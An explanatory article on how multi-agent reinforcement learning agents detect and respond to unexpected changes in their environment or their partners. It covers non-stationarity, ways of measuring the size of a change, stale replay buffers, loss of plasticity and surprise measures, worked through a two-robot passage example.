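# Detecting and responding to unexpected environment changes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

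## Learning agents in a shared environment and the changes they can meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several such programs, or agents, in one environment, such as taxis in a city, robots in a warehouse, or the soldiers of one side in a simulated battle. What these agents have learned stays useful only while the environment and the other agents behave roughly as they did during training. Roads close, operators rewrite reward functions, and a partner may suddenly change its routine. Research on unexpected change covers how agents can detect such events, pool their evidence, and respond. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learning system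 should "stop trusting what it has learned".

### A single learner

At each step an agent observes the state of the environment, meaning whatever about the present situation bears on what can happen next, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The total that an agent collects over an episode, one attempt at the task from start to finish, is its return. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

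r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) single out as key the further assumption that the transition probabilities and reward distributions stay the same over time. Such an environment is called stationary.

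An agent seldom knows T and R in advance. Many agents learn value estimates instead. The estimate Q(s, a) is a running guess at the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects the guess after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. If the old estimate is 4, the new evidence gives 10 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. A value estimate is therefore a weighted combination of past rewards that does not record when the agent received them. This does no harm in a stationary environment, where Q-learning provably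 converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

### Several learners

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends the MDP to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step.

Often the agents form a team and none of them sees the whole state. The usual model for this case is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) defines it by eight items: the agents, the states, a set of actions for each agent, the transition probabilities, one reward function for the whole team, a set of possible observations for each agent, an observation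 function that determines what each agent sees in each state, and the discount factor. A policy maps one agent's history of observations and actions to probabilities over its next action. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva use a small task to show why the local view matters. A "speaker" sees the colour of the goal but cannot move, while a "listener" can move and sees where the landmarks are but learns about the goal only through the speaker's message. Both receive the same reward and must work out a code by trial and error.

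Such teams are hard to train from local views alone, so most methods use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's data, for instance to score a joint action. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. This makes it harder for the agents to detect a change during execution, because they lack the team-wide view in which it would be most visible.

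A small example is two robots that share a building. In every round, each robot chooses passage A or passage B without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward. At some point, passage A closes.

| Choices in a round | Average reward while A is open | Average reward after A closes |
|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 10 | 0 |
| Both take B | 6 | 6 |
| One takes A, one takes B | 0 | 0 |

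A convention is a joint behaviour that is rewarded only if all the agents follow it. While A is open, the robots have two workable conventions, "both A" and "both B", and "both A" is the better one.

Seen from robot 1, the other robot is simply part of the environment. The true transition function T depends on both actions, but robot 1 controls only its own, a₁. What it meets in practice is T averaged over what robot 2 tends to do:

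P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The sum runs over robot 2's possible actions a₂, and π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that robot 2's policy gives to each of them in state s. If π₂ changes, P₁ changes too, even though T stays the same. The same averaging applies to rewards. If robot 2 takes A with probability p while the passage is open, robot 1 can expect 10p from choosing A and 6(1 − p) from choosing B, so A is the better choice only when p is above 0.375. If p falls from 1 to 0.5 and robot 1 keeps choosing A, its expected reward falls from 10 to 5 a round, although neither the building nor robot 1's policy has changed.

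For an agent learning alongside others, the environment can be non-stationary, meaning that the probabilities of the outcomes or rewards it meets change over time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that an agent's expected return can change even when the environment and its own policy stay fixed, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms then no longer hold. If the other agents all keep to fixed policies, the agent faces an ordinary stationary MDP, according to *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In practice, the other agents are usually learning too. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example. One player comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first adjusts to that,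 and the two may never settle on fixed strategies.

### Kinds of change

An unexpected change is a lasting shift in the probabilities an agent encounters, one that neither its training nor any announcement has prepared it for. The change point is the moment the shift takes effect. Changes differ in what they alter, how quickly they happen, who can observe them, and whether they do harm.

An environment change alters the rules of the environment, and the simplest kind changes its dynamics. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, describe five miners in a mine where a cave-in can block a path overnight, so that a step that used to lead to the next cell now leaves the miner in place. A reward change alters what movements are worth but not where they lead. For example, in one test by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, the target moved from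 the original goal to the landmark farthest from it. In another test, they changed what the agents observe by recolouring the landmarks from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, so the speaker and listener had a code for colours that no longer occurred.

Team membership can also change. To the remaining agents, a departure looks much like a partner switching to a policy of doing nothing, but it can still reduce their rewards. In the mine, a single miner can dig iron worth $100, but gold, worth $800, takes two miners striking together, so a miner who loses its partner can no longer dig gold.

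A policy switch is an abrupt change in another agent's policy while the environment itself stays the same. Kim and colleagues trained teams with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, against several opponent strategies in SMAX, a benchmark of simulated battles. The teams won about 60% of their battles against strategies from training and roughly 20% against strategies they had never met. The opponent's strategy was fixed for each episode, so these figures measure how much worse the teams did against unfamiliar strategies, not how quickly they could notice a switch partway through a battle.

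Preparing agents for one kind of change does not necessarily protect them against others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) found that policies that withstood random disturbance of every agent's actions could still fail when the disturbance affected just one agent's observations.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort other agents by how fast they adapt, into those that do not adapt at all, those that adapt slowly and those that adapt drastically. An agent adapts slowly if its policy changes by less than some small bound ε from one round to the next. Drastic adaptation has no such bound. Small steps can still add up to a large change, which blurs the distinction. Suppose that robot 2 starts out always taking A and lowers that probability by one percentage point a round. After 63 rounds the probability has fallen below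 0.375, and robot 1 would now do better with B. A detector built to find jumps has little to detect here, because the policy changes so little in any single round.

Changes can also recur. An opponent may drop a strategy and then return to it, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues want a learner to recognise the return and reuse its earlier response instead of relearning it. The learner must therefore keep its old policy, because an agent that erases its memory after every change has to learn from scratch each time.

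The changes an agent can detect depend on what it observes. The same survey orders the possibilities from least to most information: an agent may see only its own rewards, the others' actions as well, or both their actions and payoffs, or it may know the complete reward function from the start. If robot 1 sees only its own reward, a 0 after choosing A could mean that the passage is closed or that robot 2 went to B. If it can also see where robot 2 went after each round, a 0 with both robots in A points to a closed passage. Deciding whether the passage or the partner has changed is the problem of attribution, which needs its own methods. Teammates who observe different things also learn of the same change in different ways. When the landmarks are recoloured, the speaker sees the new goal colour at once, while the listener can detect the change only through odd messages and poor rewards.

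Most of the examples so far are losses, but Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022) pair a loss with a gain in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, an earlier version of the study by Shraga and colleagues. One taxi finds a familiar road blocked, and another finds a normally busy street empty. Both events are worth reporting to the other taxis, but the blocked road is much easier to discover because it stops every taxi that tries its usual route, whereas the empty street benefits only a taxi that happens to turn into it. The robots face a similar problem if passage A reopens after both have settled on B. They keep earning 6 a round, as they expect, and forgo another 4 with no sign in their rewards that anything has changed. A monitor that checks only for falling rewards will never detect this change. An agent can discover it only if it still tries A now and then and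 its partner tries A in the same round.

### The size of a change

Keren and colleagues define a perturbation as a function φ that turns one MDP into another (they use the term MDP for Markov games as well). An atomic perturbation changes only one basic element. They use three types, which change the distribution over next states for one state and action, the reward for one state and action, or the starting state. For one taxi in one place, a blocked road is an atomic perturbation of the transition function that sets the probability of crossing into the next cell to zero. A passenger's change of destination requires two atomic perturbations, one to remove the reward at the old drop-off point and one to add a reward at the new one.

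Keren and colleagues argue that the number of atomic perturbations between two environments is a misleading measure of their distance, because a single alteration that turns a positive reward into a negative one can overturn the agents' whole behaviour and still counts as only 1. The same problem arises with the two robots if the pair is treated as one decision-maker that picks a joint action. Closing passage A alters one entry, the reward for "both A", and makes the best convention worthless. Raising the reward for splitting up from 0 to 0.1 gives neither robot a reason to act differently, but it counts as twice as large a change because it alters two entries, one for each robot that could be the one in A.

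They turn instead to a measure that Song, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, had developed to find out which old tasks resemble a new one closely enough to be worth learning from. It compares a state s in one MDP with a state s′ in the other:

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { |r(s, a) − r′(s′, a)| + c · K(P(s, a), P′(s′, a)) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. K is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread over the states, K is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where moving a unit of sand from one state to another takes work equal to the distance d between them. Because d is defined in terms of itself, the computation starts with all distances at zero and updates them repeatedly until they stop changing. The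 constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much later consequences weigh against immediate rewards. Keren and colleagues add up the distances between all pairs of matching states and call the sum the magnitude of the perturbation.

The robots' game has a single state, to which every round returns. Closing A changes one reward by 10, so the size of the change is d = 10 + c · d, or d = 10 / (1 − c). With c = 0.5, the closure has size 20, while the tweak to the reward for splitting up has size 0.2. This ordering is right, but the measure has limitations too. It doesn't distinguish increases in reward from decreases, so raising the reward for passage A to 20 would have the same size as cutting it to 0. It also doesn't depend on what the agents actually do. If the reward for "both B" fell to 0 while A stayed open, the change would have size 12, even though two robots that always take A would receive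 the same rewards as before.

The measured size of a change also depends on how the distances between states are combined, so an added wall has no single correct size. Song and colleagues compare two four-cell mazes that differ by one obstacle. The Hausdorff metric takes the largest distance from any state in one maze to its nearest counterpart in the other. It puts the mazes 20 apart, entirely because of the one open cell that the obstacle removes. The Kantorovich metric spreads the comparison over all the cells, and applying it to their table of state distances gives 8.75.

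Shraga and colleagues, in a text revised in 2025, are less critical of the plain count, which they consider good enough for their experiments despite "some limitations". However, they report the magnitudes of changes in those experiments using Song and colleagues' measure, with upper bounds of 50, 150 and 200. Values of this measure grow with the scale of the rewards and the number of states, so a change of size 150 in one environment is hard to compare with a change of size 150 in another.

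### Noise, rare events and unfamiliar situations

Many things can surprise an agent when its environment hasn't changed. The most common is noise, meaning outcomes that vary while their probabilities stay fixed. An average of 10 from passage A might come from a reward of 20 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. A single 0 would then mean little, and any given five rounds would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving no reward. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva report that exploration, random transitions and ordinary learning all make a team's returns vary widely between episodes. A real change can also affect returns less than this noise does. In their experiments, the recoloured landmarks had broken the code between speaker and listener, yet the affected teams' average return differed only slightly from that of teams that had met no change.

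Other learning agents make unexpected changes even harder to distinguish. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that the non-stationarity these agents cause comes from a structured learning process and does not resemble white noise. More data averages out white noise, but more data on a partner that is still learning gives an average of policies the partner has already abandoned. Something is therefore always changing while a team is training, and an unexpected change has to be distinguished from the changes caused by learning.

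A rare event can still be part of the environment that agents know. Suppose that throughout training, a cleaning crew shuts passage A at random for one round in a thousand. A closure is then surprising, but the right response is to carry on. The decision is harder if the crew occasionally stays for a hundred rounds. After A has been shut for fifty rounds, a long clean and a permanent closure explain the observations equally well, and which is more likely depends on how common each was beforehand. Whether the closure counts as a change in the environment also depends on the agent's model. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a family of methods that represent the environment as several stationary modes with random jumps between them. If an agent's model includes an "A closed" mode, the closure is one more transition, and the agent only updates its belief about the current mode. If the model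 has no such mode, the same closure falls outside what the model can represent.

Finally, an agent can mistake a situation that is new to it for a change in the environment. A robot that enters a wing of the building for the first time will predict badly there because it has no experience of the place, even though nothing in the building has changed. This kind of novelty is easy to recognise when the agent keeps a record of where it has been, but much harder to recognise in another agent's behaviour. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use the example of Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Its actions may keep changing even though its rule never does. Similarly, the opponents in Kim and colleagues' battles follow a fixed policy but move and attack differently as the other side's positions change.

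Suppose robot 2 follows such a copying rule, and passage A is open and gives a steady reward of 10. As long as robot 1 takes A, robot 2 also takes A, and its record is identical to that of a partner that always takes A. Then robot 1 tries B once to see what reward it gives. Robot 2 copies the previous round and takes A, so both get 0. In the next round, robot 1 returns to A while robot 2 copies the earlier choice of B, and both get 0 again. After months of steady reward, robot 1 has received two zeros in a row, the second from its usual choice, even though no passage has closed and robot 2's policy hasn't changed.

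## Why a learner may carry on after a change

An ordinary Q-learning robot would respond to two zeros from a closed passage just as it would to Robot 1's two zeros, which came from a copying partner. It would lower its estimates for the actions it took and continue. It stores value estimates and perhaps visit counts, but it has no variable for whether the environment has changed. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the standard assumption that the environment is stationary. Under that assumption, every reward is another sample from the same source, and a zero from a closed passage is only an unlucky draw. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify such learners as "ignore", the simplest of their five categories, because these learners treat lasting shifts as random fluctuation.

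An agent that has stopped learning can't adapt unless its policy already covers the new situation. An agent that is still learning usually adapts eventually, but several mechanisms can delay or prevent this. The agent may give too little weight to evidence of the change, or it may never receive that evidence.

### Averaging

Suppose passage A has closed and both robots keep taking it. Each robot's estimate for A starts at 10, and its estimate for B stays at 6 because nobody goes there. If every round counts as a separate episode, there is no next state to consider, and the Q-learning update reduces to

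Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · r

With r = 0, each visit multiplies the estimate by 1 − α, so after n visits it is 10 · (1 − α)ⁿ. The robot prefers B once this falls below 6, which requires (1 − α)ⁿ < 0.6, or n > ln 0.6 / ln(1 − α). This takes 5 visits for α = 0.1 and 51 for α = 0.01.

A plain average gives every past visit the same weight. If the first 1,000 visits have an average reward of 10 and the next n visits have a reward of 0, the average becomes 10,000 / (1,000 + n). It takes 667 zero-reward visits for this average to fall below 6.

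| Learning rule | Estimate for A after n zeros | Visits before the robot prefers B | Reward forgone by not taking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1 | 10 · 0.9ⁿ | 5 | 30 |
| Step size 0.01 | 10 · 0.99ⁿ | 51 | 306 |
| Plain average, 1,000 earlier visits | 10,000 / (1,000 + n) | 667 | 4,002 |

The last column assumes that both robots switch in the same round, which they do here because they share their rewards and learning rule. Robots that learn at different speeds would switch in different rounds.

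A plain average is a form of Q-learning with a step size of 1/k on the k-th visit. Shrinking the step size this way secures Q-learning's convergence guarantee, but it also makes an experienced learner slow to react to a change.

A large step size also makes a robot's estimates more sensitive to chance. Suppose the open passage gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, as in the earlier example. At α = 0.1, five zeros in a row are enough to make a robot leave the passage even though it is still open. In the long run, the standard deviation of its estimate for the open passage would be about 2.3, compared with 0.7 at α = 0.01.

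The robot has the evidence throughout but gives it too little weight. If A had always given a reward of exactly 10, a single reward of 0 while both robots were inside would have proved that something had changed.

Collecting more data doesn't correct an outdated estimate if the learner pools data from before and after the change. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) includes a poker test in which an opponent loses an exploitable weakness halfway through the recorded hands. As more hands were recorded, the value estimated from all of them rose while the real value against the current opponent fell, and the gap widened from 0.38 to 0.51. An estimate from only the most recent hands had a gap of about zero.

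Methods that adjust a policy directly can be slow to adapt for a related reason. Many of them limit how far one update may move the policy, because they estimate the update's effect from data that the previous policy collected. Liu and colleagues argue that this limit can keep the policy close to the old optimum for a long time after an abrupt change.

### Stale replay

Many deep learning agents train from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Each entry, called a transition, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer, which lets it learn more from each step of experience. The buffer discards old transitions only when it is full and new ones arrive.

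If a replay buffer can hold a million transitions and the environment changes at step 500,000, then at step 600,000, 500,000 of the 600,000 stored transitions describe the old environment. A random batch of 256 then contains about 213 old transitions. At step one million, half the buffer is still old, and the last old transition leaves only at step 1,500,000. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, used these settings for three of their four simulated robots and ended training at step one million, so those agents never discarded any outdated transitions.

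Random replay also cancels the advantage of a constant step size, which gives recent rewards more weight only if the learner processes them in order. When replay shuffles them, the estimate for A settles near the average of all the stored rewards for A. The buffer contains the new rewards, but the old ones outnumber them, so with 1,000 old visits stored, the robots again need about 667 new ones.

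A popular refinement of experience replay replays the transitions with the largest prediction errors more often. This can backfire after a change, because as the value estimates come to fit the new environment, the old transitions produce the largest errors and the learner replays them most. Duan and colleagues measured the average return of a simulated running robot over the first 100,000 steps after altering its friction and joint damping. With error-based replay, it was 11,835 when nothing changed and 5,204 under the largest change. Their own method, which favours old transitions that the change has affected least, scored 11,895 and 9,856 in the same two conditions. The largest change may itself make running harder, but that can't explain the difference between the two methods under the same change.

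Discarding old data helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several learners in six environments that changed during training. PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns only from fresh data, had the highest average return in three of them, but it failed to learn a fourth task, and in another its return dropped sharply late in training. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) used a car to compare a data buffer that keeps growing with one that the learner empties every 15 episodes. After episode 14, the car's maximum throttle fell to a quarter within three episodes, and at first the policy still attempted the drifting manoeuvre it had learned. The learner that emptied its buffer later found a way to park without drifting. However, its first scheduled reset happened to almost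 coincide with the change, and an agent facing an unannounced change can't rely on such timing.

The clearest multi-agent case is *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained teams with QMIX, a method that uses a "mixing network" to combine each agent's value estimates into a value for the team. A language model turned an operator's instructions (to avoid collisions, for example) into five weights. The weights set a bonus, about a twentieth the size of the task's own reward, for features such as coverage and speed. In the harshest condition, the language model reissued the weights before every episode. The replay buffer held 5,000 episodes, each labelled with the bonus in force when the team played it, so one batch could mix many versions of the reward.

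The table gives success rates on three tasks, averaged over five training runs. In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, agents have to pick up food together. SMAC 3m is a simulated battle between two teams of three soldiers.

| Task | No bonus | Weights reissued every episode | Weights frozen within phases | Weights smoothed |
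|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| SMAC 3m | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Performance collapsed in all five Simple Spread runs but in no other environment. Without the bonus, the foraging team almost never found a reward, so even an inconsistent bonus helped a lot. In the battles, the average barely changed, but individual runs ranged from 90% to 100%. Both remedies make the weights change more slowly. One holds them constant for a long phase of training, and the other moves them only a fifth of the way to their new values in each episode.

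It is unclear how much of the collapse is due to stale replay. Keddouri and colleagues list it as one of four interacting causes, along with a reward that changes faster than the value estimates can follow, and they leave the obvious test, varying the buffer size, to future work. Some of their results suggest that stale data alone isn't enough to cause the collapse. When they replaced the mixing network with VDN, which simply adds up the agents' values, the team still learned from replayed experience with outdated labels. Yet success in Simple Spread fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the spread between runs.

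They also tried a single, lasting change. They took a trained Simple Spread team with a success rate of 80%, fixed the reward weights at new values and trained it for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less under each of three instructions. Because the new weights stayed constant, a continually changing reward can't explain the drop. But there was no comparison run with the old weights, so restarting training may itself have caused it. In either case, these agents did worse than if they had carried on as before, because they lost a skill that the task still required.

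### Too little exploration

An agent can't learn about a change in a place it never visits. Many learners take a random action with some probability ε, which starts near 1 and shrinks during training, so they explore little by the time a late change happens. Störck and colleagues suspect that this is why DQN, the standard version of Q-learning with a neural network, failed to adapt in their tests.

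A learner discovers losses more easily than improvements. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this in their textbook with two mazes, which *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university exercise sheet, reproduces. In one maze, a barrier blocks the agent's route after 1,000 steps. In the other, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps while the old route still works. An agent called Dyna-Q, which plans with a learned model of the maze, finds the way round the barrier after a delay but never discovers the shortcut. A version that gets a bonus for trying actions it has not tried for a long time finds both.

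A second agent makes improvements much harder to find. In the robot example, both robots have settled on B when passage A reopens, and their estimates for A may have fallen to 0 by then. If one robot could get the reward of 10 alone and tried A once in 20 rounds, its estimate would pass 6 after nine tries at step size 0.1, or about 180 rounds. But both robots have to try A in the same round, which happens on average only once in 400 rounds if they experiment independently. In the other 19 of every 20 tries, the partner is in B and the reward is 0. The average reward for trying A is therefore 0.5, and the estimate for A stays around that value, well below 6.

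A learner can also fail to notice that a place it no longer visits has got worse. If B closes while both robots are using A, their estimate of 6 for B is wrong from then on. This does no harm until A closes too and they turn to B. With neural networks, such estimates can change even without new visits. Störck and colleagues trained DQN to rock a weak car up a hill while its engine gradually lost power. The network came to drastically overestimate the values around the goal, even as the car's old way of reaching it stopped working.

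### Partial observation and helpful teammates

Sometimes the agent cannot observe the evidence of a change. Poker players, for example, see an opponent's cards only if the hand reaches a showdown. In the test where the opponent drops its weakness, a statistic based only on public play couldn't detect the switch because it showed no sign of either phase, and a longer record of public play would not have helped.

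Teammates can hide a fault as well, by making up for it. Imagine a kitchen with ten orders per episode and two cooks who can each prepare eight dishes. If one cook's arm jams and it manages only two, the other can prepare eight, and the team still fills all ten orders. The shared reward is unchanged. Should the second cook then slow down to six, the team fills only eight orders, and the return falls for the first time. Anyone who looks for the cause at that moment will find the smaller and more recent of the two faults. (A change can also barely move the return with no compensation involved.)

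Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, a set of test environments for teams that learn many tasks in sequence, note that their scoring can miss changes in how a team divides its work. Two simulated cooks can deliver the same number of soups while swapping roles, or while one of them does all the work. How well a team can mask a fault depends on its spare capacity. In the easiest kitchens, a single cook can often complete the task. In the hardest, walls usually divide the room so that neither cook can make soup alone, and a breakdown would stop deliveries at once. The paper's point is about scoring, and showing how often learned teams mask faults would take a different experiment that disables a cook midway and tracks both the return and each cook's workload. A masked fault doesn't show in the team's reward, but the cook with the extra work could notice it from its own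 workload.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can leave a neural network less able to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated ant was trained with PPO on ground whose friction kept changing. The ant at first adjusted its gait to each change, but did so less and less well as training went on. Such an agent has evidence of the change and may register large errors, but its network changes too little in response.

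Cooperative teams show the same decline. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two agents on five payoff tables in turn, then on the first one again. They ran a similar sequence with teams of five in simulated battles. Teams trained with QMIX or the related method QPLEX did worse when they returned to the task they had once mastered than a newly initialised network given the same amount of training. Forgetting alone wouldn't explain this, since a network that had only forgotten the task should relearn it about as well as a new one learns it.

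The researchers attribute part of the problem to "stagnant neurons", units whose weights are large but hardly change. For each unit, they divide the size of its gradient, the signal that drives learning, by the size of its incoming weights. A unit is stagnant if this ratio, averaged over time, is less than a quarter of the average for its layer. Stagnant units were concentrated in the mixing network. When the researchers altered the gradients to create more of them, errors in the payoff game grew, which supports a causal role, at least in that small game. The mixing network is used only during training, so the finding matters for teams that continue centralized training after a change.

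The size of the effect varies. Tomilin and colleagues trained a team on the same ten kitchens once, three times and ten times. Their measure of lost learning performance rose from 0 to 0.17 and then 0.20, and the share of inactive neurons from 41% to 43% and then 51%. They call this notably milder than in earlier studies, despite more than ten billion steps of training, and suspect that separate output layers for each task protected the rest of the network. But the learner must know which task it faces to use those layers. It isn't given this information after an unannounced change, so the effect may not be as mild in that case.

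Multi-agent learning may add its own causes. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) suggests that agents can overfit to the coordination patterns they form early, and notes that work on plasticity in teams is still sparse. The causes are unsettled even for single agents. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses, which links plasticity loss to exploration. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that it could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks and slow it in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, though,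 the main failure was unstable value learning, so a long-trained agent that can't adapt has not necessarily lost its plasticity.

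## Measures of surprise

A learner that treats every reward as a sample from the same source needs a measure that rises when the source changes. Such measures are collectively called surprise. Some measure how badly an observation fits what the agent expected, and others measure how far it shifts the agent's beliefs. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 published definitions and note that researchers have not agreed on one. The choice matters in practice because two of the most common definitions peak at different moments of the same event.

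### Unlikely observations and changed beliefs

Shannon surprise comes from information theory. It depends only on the probability p(y) that the agent gave to an observation y before seeing it:

S(y) = −log p(y)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An observation the agent was sure of scores 0, the result of a fair coin toss scores 0.69, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

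Bayesian surprise needs an agent with explicit beliefs, meaning a probability π(θ) for each possible state of affairs θ. Bayes' rule turns these into new probabilities π′(θ) after the observation. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one:

S = Σ π′(θ) · log [π′(θ) / π(θ)]

If the observation leaves the belief as it was, Bayesian surprise is 0, however improbable the observation.

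Suppose a robot fails to get through passage A 5% of the time when the passage is open and every time when it is closed. The robot initially assigns a 1% probability to the passage being closed. It therefore expects to fail with probability 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.05 = 0.0595, so a failure has a Shannon surprise of −ln 0.0595, or about 2.8 nats. After one failure, its probability that the passage is closed rises to 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 0.17. The robot then fails twice more.

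| Failure | Belief that A is closed | Shannon surprise (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 → 0.17 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.17 → 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Third | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

Shannon surprise is highest at the first failure, when the robot least expects one, but Bayesian surprise is highest at the second, which convinces the robot that A is probably closed. Bayesian surprise equals Shannon surprise minus the average surprise of the same event under the robot's new belief. A failure has zero surprise if the passage is closed and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats, if it is open. After the first failure, the robot still thinks A is open with probability 0.83 and attributes the failure mostly to bad luck. Subtracting 0.83 · 3.0 ≈ 2.5 from the Shannon surprise of 2.8 nats leaves a Bayesian surprise of about 0.3. For the second failure, subtracting 0.6 from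 1.6 leaves about 1.0. By the third, Shannon surprise is already small, so Bayesian surprise is small too.

At a fourth failure both measures would be about 0.01, although the passage is still closed. Surprise is high while an agent is learning about a change and falls once it has learned. An agent that neither records the surprise when it occurs nor acts on its updated belief can't rely on later surprise to detect the same change.

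### Prediction errors and value errors

Many deep learning agents hold no explicit beliefs of this kind. They may have a learned model that predicts the next observation. Its prediction error is the observation minus the prediction, usually squared or taken as an absolute value. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relate this error to Shannon surprise in *Mutual Information Surprise*. If the model assumes Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, Shannon surprise is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. An error of 3 then adds 4.5 nats when σ is 1, but only 0.045 when σ is 10. The raw error is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether an error of that size is unusual.

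A value error, the term in brackets in the Q-learning update, compares rewards with the agent's own estimates. For the two robots it reduces to r − Q, which is −10 in the first round after passage A closes. Its sign distinguishes losses from gains, which neither Shannon nor Bayesian surprise does. But a value error responds only to changes that affect the return. When the landmarks in the speaker–listener task change colour, the prediction error of an observation model can be large at once, while the value error may hardly change.

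Value errors also shrink as the estimate adjusts. At a step size of 0.1, the robot's errors are −10, −9, −8.1 and so on, even if its behavior never changes. If the open passage gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, the error is about +10 or −10 in every ordinary round, so the −10 after a closure doesn't stand out.

### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues object that the classical measures score observations one at a time and say little about whether the system is still learning. Their alternative tracks how much an input x reveals about an output y. This is the mutual information,

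I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

where H(y) is the entropy of y, its average Shannon surprise, and H(y | x) is the entropy that remains once x is known. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimated value when m new observations join the n old ones:

MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

Some change is normal, because estimates shift as data accumulate. With probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a small number chosen in advance, a system whose true mutual information is constant should stay within

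[log(n + m) − log n] ± √(2m · log(2/ρ)) · log(n + m) / (n + m)

This version applies when there are few samples relative to the number of possible inputs and outputs. When the samples far outnumber the possible values, the middle of the range is close to zero. A value above the range means the inputs now carry more information about the outputs than before, and a value below it means they carry less.

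Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a rule that returns the last digit of a whole number, starting from 100 examples. The measure stayed within its range while the system explored new numbers under the same rule. It fell below the range when the system observed the same example a hundred times, and also when random digits replaced the answers. It rose above the range when a noisy rule became exact, and when a new region produced outputs that had not occurred before. Shannon and Bayesian surprise fluctuated without a clear pattern. However, the comparison partly tests the model used to compute them, a Gaussian process that assumes a smooth function, while the last-digit rule drops from 9 to 0 at every tenth number.

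In a second test, ten mobile sensors estimated a simulated pollution map that kept changing. A policy responded to mutual information surprise by adjusting where the sensors sampled or by separating old data from new. Adding this policy reduced the average error of a Shannon-based sampling strategy from 6.64 to 1.60, and that of a standard strategy without surprise from 2.07 to 1.49. Neither test involved reinforcement learning or several learners.

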